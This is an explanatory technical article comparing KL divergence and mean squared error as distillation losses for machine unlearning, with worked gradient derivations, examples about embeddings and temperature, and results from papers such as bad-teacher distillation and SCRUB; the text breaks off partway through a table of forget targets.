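# KL Divergence and Mean Squared Error as Distillation Losses for Machine Unlearning

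## What is unlearning by distillation, and what do its two losses compare?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. The usual goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

Some unlearning methods use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student typically imitates one teacher on the forget set and a different one on the retain set. A loss measures how far the student is from each teacher. The two common losses are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, usually computed on output probabilities, and mean squared error (MSE), usually computed on vectors inside the network.

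### Why remove data, and why not simply retrain?

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) argued that erasing the stored record is not enough, because a model may have memorised it. Copyright is another motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points to the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over alleged unauthorised use of their articles. Other motives are unrelated to anyone's rights. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists outdated examples, wrong labels, data that carries harmful biases and data that an attacker has poisoned.

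Developers of language models often want to remove an ability, such as helping someone build a bomb, rather than specific training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a different problem and should have a different name. They would keep "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data. No definite list of training examples corresponds to the ability, and somebody has to decide whether the model should lose only the weapon instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. Much of the language-model literature uses "unlearning" for both goals, although they have different standards of success.

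The one sure way to delete data from a model is to remove the forget set from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The result is called the retrained model, or the "gold" or "oracle" model in some papers. Subtracting the data from the existing model would be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it exactly for a deep network. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that training uses examples in random order and each weight update depends on all the previous ones, so an early example has some influence on every later update.

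Retraining a small image classifier is affordable, and researchers routinely do it to get a baseline for their experiments. Retraining a large model is far more expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, out of roughly $5 billion on research computing. A company that retrained a model would not have to repeat the exploratory work, but the final training run alone would still cost far too much to repeat for each deletion request.

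Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into separate parts and trained a model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected models. This made unlearning 4.63 times faster on a simple dataset of purchases but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection, where accuracy also fell a lot unless they started from a pretrained model. These limits have led to interest in approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights and aim to come close to a model retrained without the deleted data.

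### From an input to a probability

Take a photo of a BMW and a classifier with three classes: BMW, garbage truck and carrot. The first layer of the network turns the pixels into a vector, a list of numbers. The next layer turns that vector into another, and so on up the network. Each of these vectors is an embedding of the photo (other papers write activation, hidden state or representation). The last linear layer, the output head, turns the final embedding into one score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose they are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. A function named softmax then converts them into probabilities:

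p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, the sum runs over all classes, and T is the temperature, normally 1. At T = 1 the three probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Raising the temperature keeps the classes in the same order but flattens the distribution, so the unlikely classes have more influence on anything computed from it.

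Other kinds of network follow a similar chain. A graph network, which works on data such as social networks, computes an embedding for each node at every layer, partly from the node's neighbours. A language model computes a vector for each position in a text, and its output head produces a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

### What each loss measures

KL divergence takes its measurement at the end of the chain, after the softmax:

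KL(teacher || student) = Σ_k p_k(teacher) · log( p_k(teacher) / p_k(student) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the teacher gives each class a probability of one third, and the student is the BMW classifier above at T = 1. Then KL(teacher || student), the forward KL, is 1.95, mostly because the student gives the carrot almost no probability. KL(student || teacher), the reverse KL, is 0.89. Papers differ on which they use. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) puts the teacher first in its formula. *Distill to Delete* (Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli, 2023), a paper on unlearning in graph networks, puts the model under training first.

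MSE compares two vectors entry by entry, with no softmax and therefore no temperature:

MSE = (1/d) · Σ_i ( h_i(teacher) − h_i(student) )²

Here h is an embedding and d is the number of entries in it. Swapping the two models does not change the loss. Papers that use MSE compare the models at different places in the network. Sinha and colleagues add up the error over every layer, while Kim and colleagues apply squared error to the logits rather than the embeddings.

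Where a loss compares the student with its teacher matters because many different embeddings can produce the same probabilities, so a student can match its teacher's outputs exactly and still have quite different internal computations.

### Where the two kinds of matching come from

Both methods began as ways to compress models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks on the full output probabilities of large ones, which they called soft targets. These contain information that a single correct label lacks. For example, a good classifier that sees a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, so its outputs also carry information about which classes look alike. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also matched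 soft targets at a temperature of 20; the large network made 67. When they removed every 3 from the data used for distillation, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one bias term. This complicates unlearning, because a teacher can pass on knowledge of a class through examples of other classes. Matching internal layers goes back to *FitNets*, in which Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained the middle layer of a thin student to predict the middle layer of a wider teacher by minimising squared error. They added a small trainable mapping between the layers because their sizes differed, then continued with ordinary soft-target training. In unlearning, the teacher and student normally share an architecture, so the mapping is unnecessary.

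### The two-part objective

Unlearning by distillation puts two such imitations into one loss. Sinha and colleagues write it as

Loss = α · Loss_retain + (1 − α) · Loss_forget

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The student starts as a copy of the original model. On the retain set its teacher is a second copy with frozen weights, an arrangement known as self-distillation, since the model is imitating itself. On the forget set the teacher is a model that lacks the knowledge in question, for example a network with random weights. At the first step the student already agrees with its retain teacher, so the retain loss is close to zero. It begins to pull only when the forget loss has moved the weights, and from then on α decides how hard.

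Pairing a forget term with a retain term is not special to distillation. According to Xu and colleagues, most unlearning methods that work by optimisation do it. The simplest forget term just pushes up the model's ordinary error on the forget set, and nothing in that term says where to stop. A forget teacher does supply a stopping point. The difficulty then moves to the choice of teacher. The ideal one would be the retrained model, but anybody who had that would not need to unlearn, so every forget teacher in practical use is a stand-in. A student can drive its forget loss to zero by copying a poor stand-in perfectly. (Some methods do without a forget teacher: Kurmanji and colleagues keep a single teacher and push the student away from it on the forget set.)

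The objective leaves open where in the network to match, which distance to use and which teacher to copy. These are separate choices, and comparisons often change more than one of them at once. Sinha and colleagues test three strategies:

- KL divergence on the outputs, with an untrained network as forget teacher.
- MSE on the embeddings of all layers, again with an untrained network as forget teacher.
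- MSE on the embeddings of all layers, with forget targets taken from a trained model's embeddings of unconnected nodes.

Switching from KL divergence on outputs to MSE on embeddings changes both the distance measure and what it compares, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the measure alone. The two MSE strategies differ only in the forget teacher, so comparing them isolates the effect of the teacher. Isolating the effect of the measure would require applying both losses to the outputs, with the same teacher and data, as Kim and colleagues did for ordinary compression. KL divergence and MSE also have different scales, so α = 0.5 can balance forgetting and retention very differently under the two losses.

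### How to tell whether it worked

When the aim is to delete data, the standard is closeness to the retrained model. Retraining twice gives two different sets of weights, because training is partly random, so the formal definition compares probabilities. In the version that Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use, a method succeeds to degree (ε, δ) if, for every set B of possible models,

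P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in B) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Exact unlearning means ε = δ = 0. For most approximate methods on deep networks nobody knows the values of ε and δ, and researchers fall back on tests.

The simplest test compares the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models. Zhao and colleagues take the absolute gap in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and fresh test data, subtract each gap from 1, and multiply the results. A score of 1 means that the accuracies match on all three. Because the gaps are absolute, a model that forgets more than the retrained model does also loses points, and it can score lower than the original model with no unlearning. For example, suppose the retrained model classifies 80% of the forget photos correctly because it has learned from many similar ones. An unlearned model that gets none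 of them right scores at most 0.2, while the original model, which gets all of them right, could score close to 0.8.

Kurmanji and colleagues point out that overshooting can also harm privacy, because an unusually high error on an example can reveal that somebody had it removed. An attacker could exploit this through membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour, such as its loss or confidence on an example, whether that example was in the training data. For unlearning, the attacker must distinguish unlearned examples from examples the model never trained on, and unlearning succeeds if the attacker cannot. For privacy, then, the error should be only as high as the retrained model's, but for removing a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set as high as possible.

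Language-model benchmarks often measure forgetting by how little of a reference answer the model reproduces. Yoon and colleagues argue that a lower score is not always better, because a retrained model may still give a partly correct answer, while a model that refuses every question scores near zero and resembles the retrained model less. When the target is a hazardous ability, there may be no retrained model to compare against. A low score is then evidence of suppression, which may be all the developer wanted.

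These tests examine only the model's outputs, and knowledge can remain in a model without showing in its outputs. Relearning tests check for this by training the unlearned model a little further and measuring whether the knowledge returns quickly. Any model can learn the forgotten material if the extra training includes it, so the useful comparison is with a retrained model given the same extra training. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which small amounts of extra training recovered information that earlier tests had counted as forgotten. Inspecting the embeddings is a more direct check. *RULER* (2026) did this for a student that had copied a randomly initialised teacher on the forget set. The student passed the output-level tests at all three forget-set sizes, but a test of its internal representations found significant traces of the forget set each time.

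## How are KL divergence and mean squared error related mathematically?

In papers, "MSE" can mean a loss on logits or a loss on embeddings. Logit MSE is closely related to KL divergence, and the two are nearly the same at high temperature. Embedding MSE, however, can be large even when the KL divergence is zero. Better results for MSE in Kim and colleagues' logit experiments are therefore weak evidence about the embedding loss that Sinha and colleagues use for unlearning.

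### What temperature does to KL

Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. The teacher's probabilities are fixed, so only the student's log-probabilities matter. For the softmax at temperature T,

∂ log p_j / ∂z_k = (1/T) · (1[j = k] − p_k)

where z_k is the student's logit for class k, and 1[j = k] is 1 when j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Multiply by −p_j(teacher), sum over j, and the gradient of KL(teacher || student) comes out as (1/T) · (p_k(student) − p_k(teacher)). At high temperatures this shrinks like 1/T², so papers usually multiply the loss by T². That leaves

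∂Loss/∂z_k = T · ( p_k(student) − p_k(teacher) )

In the BMW photo example, the teacher's logits are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −1 for carrot. If the student's are 5, −1 and 2, it gets the BMW right but ranks carrot above garbage truck. At T = 1 the gradient on the carrot logit is only 0.045, because both models give the carrot a small probability. It rises to 0.46 at T = 3 and 0.92 at T = 20.

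Kim and colleagues worked out both limits. As T goes to 0, the softmax puts all its probability on the top class. The gradient, divided by T, becomes 1 for the student's top class, minus 1 for the teacher's, and cancels to zero if they agree. They call this label matching. In the BMW example there is nothing left to learn, since both models have BMW on top. As T goes to infinity, the gradient becomes

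(1/K) · ( z_k(student) − z_k(teacher) − m )

where K is the number of classes and m is the average of z(student) − z(teacher) over all of them. They call this logit matching. For the carrot it gives exactly 1. Without m, it would be the gradient of logit MSE, up to a constant factor.

Hinton and colleagues had left m out by assuming that both models' logits average to zero. Kim and colleagues found that this was nearly true of their teacher, but that the student's mean logit drifted further from zero at higher temperatures. The extra term exactly cancels the pull that MSE exerts on the mean, so nothing holds the mean in place. This is true at every temperature, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged. Kim and colleagues describe the term as a force that pushes the mean away, which is less accurate.

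Kim and colleagues think the drift is a problem. In their experiments, KL at infinite temperature stretched the student's final embeddings compared with MSE. It also gave a larger calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on the training images, 14.38% against 10.46%. A different group, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), argue in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* that a shift shared by all logits is harmless, and that a loss that forbids it rules out good students. Their alternative loss compares differences between pairs of logits, so the shift cancels out. With equal weight on every pair, its gradient is exactly twice the infinite-temperature gradient above.

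### Which worked better in image classifiers?

Kim and colleagues trained small image classifiers to imitate larger ones, mostly without using the true labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, the teacher network was WRN-28-4. The student was the smaller WRN-16-2, which reaches 72.68% test accuracy when it learns from labels alone. They then repeated the experiment with a poor teacher that they had stopped training after 10 epochs, when it classified only 53.77% of its training images correctly.

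| Loss | Student's accuracy, good teacher | Student's accuracy, poor teacher |
|---|---|---|
| KL, T = 0.1 | – | 51.64% |
| KL, T = 0.5 | – | 52.07% |
| KL, T = 1 | 72.90% | 51.36% |
| KL, T = 3 | 74.24% | – |
| KL, T = 5 | 74.88% | 50.11% |
| KL, T = 20 | 75.15% | 49.69% |
| KL, T → ∞ | 75.51% | 49.46% |
| Logit MSE | 75.54% | 49.20% |

As the loss gets closer to logit matching, accuracy rises with the good teacher but falls with the poor one. Nearly all of MSE's lead over KL at T = 3 comes from the temperature, since KL in the infinite limit is only 0.03 points behind MSE. Kim and colleagues also tried four other students with the good teacher. MSE was best or tied for best each time, but it led the best KL temperature by at most about 0.3 points, and another random seed might reverse some of those results.

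MSE did badly on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 student with a ResNet-152 teacher reached 77.15% with the standard KL setting and 75.84% with MSE, which is worse than the 76.28% it gets from labels alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that logit matching doesn't suit large tasks. Their own numbers only half support this, because KL at T = 20 is closer to logit matching than the standard setting is, and it did best of all at 77.52%. (They also took the standard KL figure from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

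They also tested bad teaching by randomly changing some of the training labels to wrong ones. A student that matched the teacher's logits still did better than one that learned directly from the labels when fewer than half the labels were wrong, but not when more than half were. KL at T = 0.5 gave the best results with wrong labels.

In unlearning, unlike in compression, the forget teacher is bad on purpose, and the student is supposed to end up equally bad on the forget set. A loss that copies a bad teacher more faithfully may therefore suit the forget set better. This is an inference that the experiments support only loosely, partly because Kim and colleagues didn't test unlearning. For the poor teacher, they report the students' accuracy but not how closely the students copied it. (With the good teacher they did measure closeness, and the MSE student's logits were the closest.) Their poor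 teacher was also half-trained, whereas a teacher with random weights has learned nothing about the classes.

### Do these results hold for language models?

KL divergence and mean squared error (MSE) can give very different results as distillation losses. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model to imitate a 9-billion-parameter one on 100 billion tokens of text. Compared with ordinary training, KL raised the average benchmark score by 2.6%, while MSE lowered it by 7.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained with KL scored 11.5 and the one trained with MSE scored 3.9.

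Peng and colleagues point out the conflict with the 2021 results and suggest that language models have different training dynamics. A simpler explanation may be that they computed MSE between probabilities, not logits. Their general formula puts probabilities into the loss, and they kept at most 100 tokens of the teacher's output at each position. Squared error between probabilities is a different loss from both KL divergence and MSE between logits, and its gradient is tiny for any token to which the student assigns a low probability.

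*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) does use logits in its comparison of the two losses. Its experiments added each loss in turn to the ordinary training loss of Nemotron-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. KL again did better than MSE, but by a much smaller margin, with a validation loss of 2.117 compared with 2.144 (lower is better).

Vocabulary size probably explains much of this. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that only 0.0023% of the probabilities a GPT-2 model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary were above 0.01, which is roughly one token per position in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Nearly all the terms in an unweighted logit MSE therefore come from tokens that the model would almost never produce. The researchers also give an example with two sets of logits, (−1, −4, 4) and (1, −9, 6). The resulting probabilities are almost identical,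 with a KL divergence of about 0.002, but the summed squared error between the logits is 33.

One remedy is to weight the tokens. When Kim, Shin and colleagues distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion, the choice of weights mattered far more than the choice between KL and MSE. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, averaged over five test sets:

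| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| KL(teacher \|\| student) | 16.68 |
| Logit MSE, all tokens equal | 8.63 |
| Logit MSE, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.39 |
| Logit MSE, weighted by the teacher's probabilities | 0.09 |

The collapse in the last row may happen because tokens with almost no probability under the teacher get almost no weight in the loss, so the student can give them huge logits with little penalty. Weighting by the student's probabilities avoids that problem but isn't reliable either. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on only 1,000 GSM8K examples, solved none of the test problems with student-weighted MSE and 24% with KL.

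There may be no single best loss. In *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation*, Verbii and Lee (2026) compared several losses, though not MSE, on two pairs of small language models. In one pair, the teacher was barely better than a student trained on the data alone, and every distillation loss produced a worse student than that. In the other pair, the teacher was clearly better, ordinary forward KL beat training on the data alone, and the ranking of the losses changed. They conclude that the best loss depends on how much better the teacher is than the student. Neither pair includes a teacher that is worse than the student, as a forget teacher is by design.

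### Which changes to an embedding affect KL?

Embedding MSE needs a separate comparison, because KL depends on an embedding only through the output head. Write the head as z = Wh + b, where h is the final embedding. Suppose the teacher's embedding is h, the student's is h + d, and both use the same head. Their logits then differ by δ = Wd. If p is the teacher's vector of probabilities at T = 1, the divergence is exactly

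KL(teacher || student) = log( Σ_k p_k · exp(δ_k) ) − Σ_k p_k · δ_k

For a small change, expanding the exponential leaves half the variance of δ, with each class counted in proportion to its probability:

KL ≈ ½ · dᵀ Wᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) W d

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) gives the same local form for both directions of KL. The summed squared error of the embedding is dᵀd.

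A change d has no effect on KL if the head maps it to zero (Wd = 0) or if it moves every logit by the same amount. It has very little effect if it moves only the logits of improbable classes. Suppose a classifier has 10 classes and a 512-dimensional embedding. Its head has 10 rows, so the logits can change in at most 10 independent ways, and one of those can be the shared shift. The embedding can therefore move in at least 503 independent directions with no effect on KL, whereas MSE weights all 512 equally. Leftover traces like those in *RULER* could remain in these directions without affecting KL.

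In a small example of the difference, the embedding has three entries, and the head uses the first two unchanged as the logits of two classes. The teacher's embedding is (2, 0, 3).

| Student's embedding | KL(teacher \|\| student) | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 3) | 0.067 | 0.5 |

The two losses disagree about which student is closer. By KL the first student is perfect, although its third entry is completely wrong. By squared error it is 18 times further from the teacher than the second student, which is the only one whose outputs have changed. (The local formula gives 0.052 for the second student, a bit below the true 0.067, because the change isn't very small.)

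Conversely, when the two models share a head, KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of Wd, so KL goes to zero as the embedding error does. This is not guaranteed if the heads differ. A forget teacher with random weights has its own random head, so a student that copied the teacher's final embedding perfectly but kept its own head would still produce different outputs.

Language models are a different case, because their vocabularies are larger than their embeddings. GPT-2's head turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that the matrix of logits over many positions therefore has a rank no higher than the width of the embedding. The logits are highly redundant, and someone who knew the head and the output probabilities could in principle solve for the final embedding. If the student and teacher share the head, a KL divergence of exactly zero normally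 means their final embeddings are equal.

In practice, the outputs constrain some directions of the embedding very weakly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how strongly GPT-2's head amplifies each direction. The values drop sharply towards zero at about the 755th of the 768, so the last dozen or so directions barely move the logits. These directions can still matter, because many language models rescale the embedding just before the head. Extra length in one of them therefore shrinks all the others and changes how confident the model is. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found directions in a language model that work this way. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

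Training also never gets KL to exactly zero, and a small KL guarantees much less than a zero one. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. In their construction, the second model has the same head vectors as the first but assigns them to different labels, and its embeddings move to match. As the head vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same label for each input, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the embeddings stay fixed in two different arrangements. Nielsen and colleagues saw much the same thing in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10. Their two models have different heads, but an unlearning student starts from the original model's weights, so on the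 retain set its head begins identical to its teacher's and the problem is probably milder.

All of this concerns only the final embedding. Even if the student matches the teacher's final embedding perfectly, their earlier layers can still differ, whereas MSE over every layer constrains those layers directly.

### Does the direction of KL matter for forgetting?

Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient, to first order, when the student's probability for every token is close to the teacher's in relative terms. The choice between them should therefore matter little at first on the retain set, where the student starts as a copy of its teacher. On the forget set, the two models usually start far apart, so this result does not apply at first.

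Suppose a model has memorised an answer, and the forget teacher gives that answer a probability of one in a million. For simplicity, treat everything else the model could output as a single alternative. As the student's probability for the answer falls, the two losses, and the gradients they put on the answer's logit, change like this:

| Student's probability for the answer | Forward KL | Its gradient | Reverse KL | Its gradient |
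|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 13.79 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 12.11 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.091 |

Reverse KL is larger in every row because it averages log(student/teacher) over the student's probabilities, and that ratio is very large for the forgotten answer. If the teacher's probability for that answer fell to zero, reverse KL would become infinite, while forward KL in the middle row would stay at 2.30. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) states the usual lesson that reverse KL heavily penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher has none.

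That is true of the loss, but training depends on the gradient. In the top row, reverse KL's gradient is nearly 50 times smaller than forward KL's. With two outcomes, reverse KL's gradient equals q(1 − q) times the gap between the two models' log-odds, where q is the student's probability for the answer, and q(1 − q) approaches zero as the student becomes certain. Forget sets often contain text that the model has memorised, so this could easily happen in practice. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, can make up for a gradient that is small everywhere, but not when a retain term or less certain examples supply much larger gradients in the same update. Reverse KL has the advantage once the answer has become rare. At 1%, its gradient is nine times larger than forward KL's, so it should be better at removing the last traces of the answer.

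The direction of the KL divergence also affects what replaces the answer. Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability approaches zero for any answer the teacher gives some probability, so the student has to cover all the teacher's alternatives. Reverse KL lets it settle on a few. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over ten replacement answers and the student always picks the same one, forward KL is infinite but reverse KL is only log 10, or about 2.3. A student trained with reverse KL might therefore end up with a single stock reply. For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training has settled, the student's entropy (how spread out its probabilities are) exceeds the teacher's, on average, by exactly the remaining KL divergence. Reverse KL usually makes the student's probabilities less spread out than the teacher's, though it can do the opposite when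 the teacher is very hard to match. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the less likely tokens badly.

In ordinary distillation, whether forward or reverse KL performs better depends on the metric. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a cross-entropy on real text of 2.42 for forward KL and 2.70 for reverse KL, where lower is better. But this metric favours forward KL, because cross-entropy equals the forward KL from the data plus a constant. In a GPT-2 comparison, Kim, Shin and colleagues evaluated the text that the students generated, and reverse KL scored higher, at 18.88 to 16.68. Neither metric measures forgetting, which only unlearning experiments can test.

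The argument above also assumes that the target gives the forgotten answer almost no probability. An untrained classifier doesn't meet this assumption, because it gives every class roughly the same probability. If the target is exactly uniform over K classes, reverse KL is at most log K, while forward KL has no upper limit.

### How hard does each loss pull?

At T = 1, the gradient of forward KL with respect to any logit is the student's probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient of logit MSE is proportional to the difference between the student's logit and its target, so it is unbounded. With MSE, a student whose logit is 10 away from its target gets a gradient ten times as large as one whose logit is 1 away. In a classifier, the KL gradient would hardly change between those two cases if both students were already confidently wrong.

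The same contrast holds for embeddings. Passing the KL gradient back through the head gives Wᵀ(p(student) − p(teacher)), whose length is at most √2 times the largest singular value of W. The MSE gradient is (2/d) · (h(student) − h(teacher)), where d is now the number of entries in the embedding, and it keeps growing with the distance between the two embeddings. In unlearning, a few forget examples whose embeddings lie far from their targets can therefore dominate an MSE update, whereas KL limits the size of each example's gradient. Larger gradients may make the student forget those examples faster, but they may also do more damage to weights that the retain set depends on.

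MSE also depends on the scale of the embeddings in a way that KL doesn't. Doubling every final embedding in both models and halving the weights of both heads leaves the outputs and the KL divergence unchanged, but quadruples the MSE. When a method sums MSE over several layers, the layers with the largest vectors tend to dominate the total unless the method rescales them first.

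## How does matching soft targets make a classifier forget?

A KL loss trains the student to match its forget teacher's probabilities, so those probabilities largely determine how the student later classifies a forgotten photo. As targets, researchers have tried the output of an untrained network, equal probabilities for all classes, and the original model's output with the forgotten class removed. SCRUB, a well-known method, has no target on the forget set, which makes it hard to know when to stop training.

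### Copying an untrained network

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, proposed a two-teacher method that uses forward KL on both sets. Each image contributes one term:

- KL(original || student) if the image is in the retain set.
- KL(untrained || student) if the image is in the forget set.

The original model is called the competent teacher, and the untrained network, which has random weights, is called the incompetent teacher. In the image experiments, the student trained for one epoch on the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set, at T = 1. This was about 70 times faster than retraining.

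An untrained network gives nearly uniform probabilities because its output head usually starts with small random weights. These weights produce nearly equal logits for any photo, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 10% each when there are ten classes.

For their hardest test, Chundawat and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, then tried to forget one original class inside a broad one. For example, the student had to forget rockets but still recognise other vehicles. These are the results for a ResNet-18 classifier:

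| Forgotten photos | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, student | Attack, retrained | Attack, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets (vehicles) | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mushrooms (vegetables) | 78% | 4% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Lamps (electrical devices) | 77% | 14% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Babies (people) | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea (natural scenes) | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

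The "attack" columns give the probability, estimated by a membership inference attack, that the forgotten photos were in the training data. The student's accuracy on the retain set stayed within 1.6 points of the retrained model's.

The retrained model still labels most babies as people because it has learned from boys, girls, men and women. The student's accuracy is similar, but probably for a different reason. Accuracy depends only on the top class, and a student can flatten its probabilities almost completely without changing that class. On the baby photos, the student's outputs were closer to the untrained network's than to the retrained model's, with Jensen-Shannon divergences (a symmetric relative of KL) of 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. A student that gave "people" 17% and each of the other 19 classes about 4% would have a divergence of roughly 0.02 from a uniform teacher, and it would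 still get every baby right.

The retrained model has never seen the rocket photos, yet the attack still gives them a probability of 0.52. Chundawat and colleagues count a lower attack probability as better, but a student at 0.00 behaves differently from a model that never saw the photos, and that difference could reveal the deletion.

The flat target also causes a smaller error when the forget set is a whole class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the student still classified 4.2% of the forgotten class correctly, while the retrained model classified none correctly. Chundawat and colleagues explain that the untrained teacher assigns 10% probability to every class, including the forgotten one, and they argue that this protects privacy. The student still differs from the retrained model, which was never trained to predict the forgotten class.

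The untrained teacher's flat output seems to matter more than the network itself. A ResNet-34 student got 1% of the rockets right with an untrained ResNet-34 as its teacher, and 5% when the teacher was replaced with a generator that gives every class the same probability plus random noise. The retrained model got 4%. Using a teacher trained for one epoch on half the retain set lowered the student's divergence from the retrained model from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms.

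A flat target came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than random wrong labels did. When the team deleted 50 samples from a dataset of epileptic seizures, the student classified 74% of them correctly, compared with 70% for the retrained model. A method that trained on random labels classified 30% correctly.

### Pushing away without a target

SCRUB, the single-teacher method of Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the student away from the original model on the forget set and pulls it back on the retain set:

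Loss = α · KL_retain + γ · CE_retain − KL_forget

Each KL term is KL(original || student), averaged over its own set. CE_retain is the ordinary classification loss on the true labels, and α and γ are weights.

Without the minus sign, the KL gradient shrinks to zero as the student reaches its target. The minus sign makes the gradient on each logit equal to the original model's probability minus the student's. This gradient starts at zero because the student begins as a copy of the original, although weight decay, or layers that behave differently during training, can make their outputs differ. It then grows as the student moves away. If the original model gives BMW 95%, the gradient on the BMW logit approaches 0.95 as the student's probability for BMW nears zero. The gradient stays there, so the logit keeps falling, and the loss has no minimum. The loss also doesn't specify which class should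 replace BMW. The wrong class with the highest student probability usually gets the biggest boost, so a class that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

Kurmanji and colleagues found that only pushing the student away from the teacher on the forget set also hurt performance on the retain set, and that training on both goals together made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between an epoch of pushing on the forget set and an epoch of repair on the retain set, then finishes with extra repair epochs. Training stops when error has risen on the forget set but not on the retain set.

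Rewinding is a second rule, added for privacy, where too high an error on the forget set is also a failure. It saves the student after every epoch, measures the final student's error on fresh examples from the same distribution as the forget set, and goes back to the saved student whose forget error is closest to that number. The idea is that the final student has forgotten as much as it can, so anything it still gets right on fresh examples comes from the retain set.

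Rewinding made a large difference when SCRUB removed 100 photos of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet. Without rewinding, a membership inference attack was right 78.0% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This was worse than the 65.3% against the original model. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for the retrained model.

However, one stopping point can't suit every photo in the forget set. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They trained many models without the forget set to find the normal range of outputs for each photo, then tracked SCRUB's outputs during training. For many forget photos, the outputs came close to that range and then overshot it, at different times for different photos.

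They then gave the student the retrained models' logits as targets on the forget set and part of the retain set. The student matched the retrained models closely with less than 5% of the computation needed for full retraining, and once its outputs on a photo reached their targets, they generally stayed there. The loss was logit MSE rather than KL, which suggests that having a target solves the stopping problem. In their practical version, a linear model predicts the retrained outputs. The best predictors required thousands of retrained networks, a one-time computation that the 5% figure excludes.

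*f-SCRUB* (2025) keeps SCRUB's approach but replaces KL with other divergences. A bounded divergence would prevent the loss from decreasing without limit, but the loss would still decrease as the student moved past the retrained model's output.

### Four classes, three targets

Suppose the BMW classifier has a fourth class, bicycle, and its logits for a photo are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck, 1 for bicycle and −1 for carrot. The forget set is all the BMW photos. Three possible targets for this photo are:

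| | BMW | Garbage truck | Bicycle | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 93.4% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Uniform target | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
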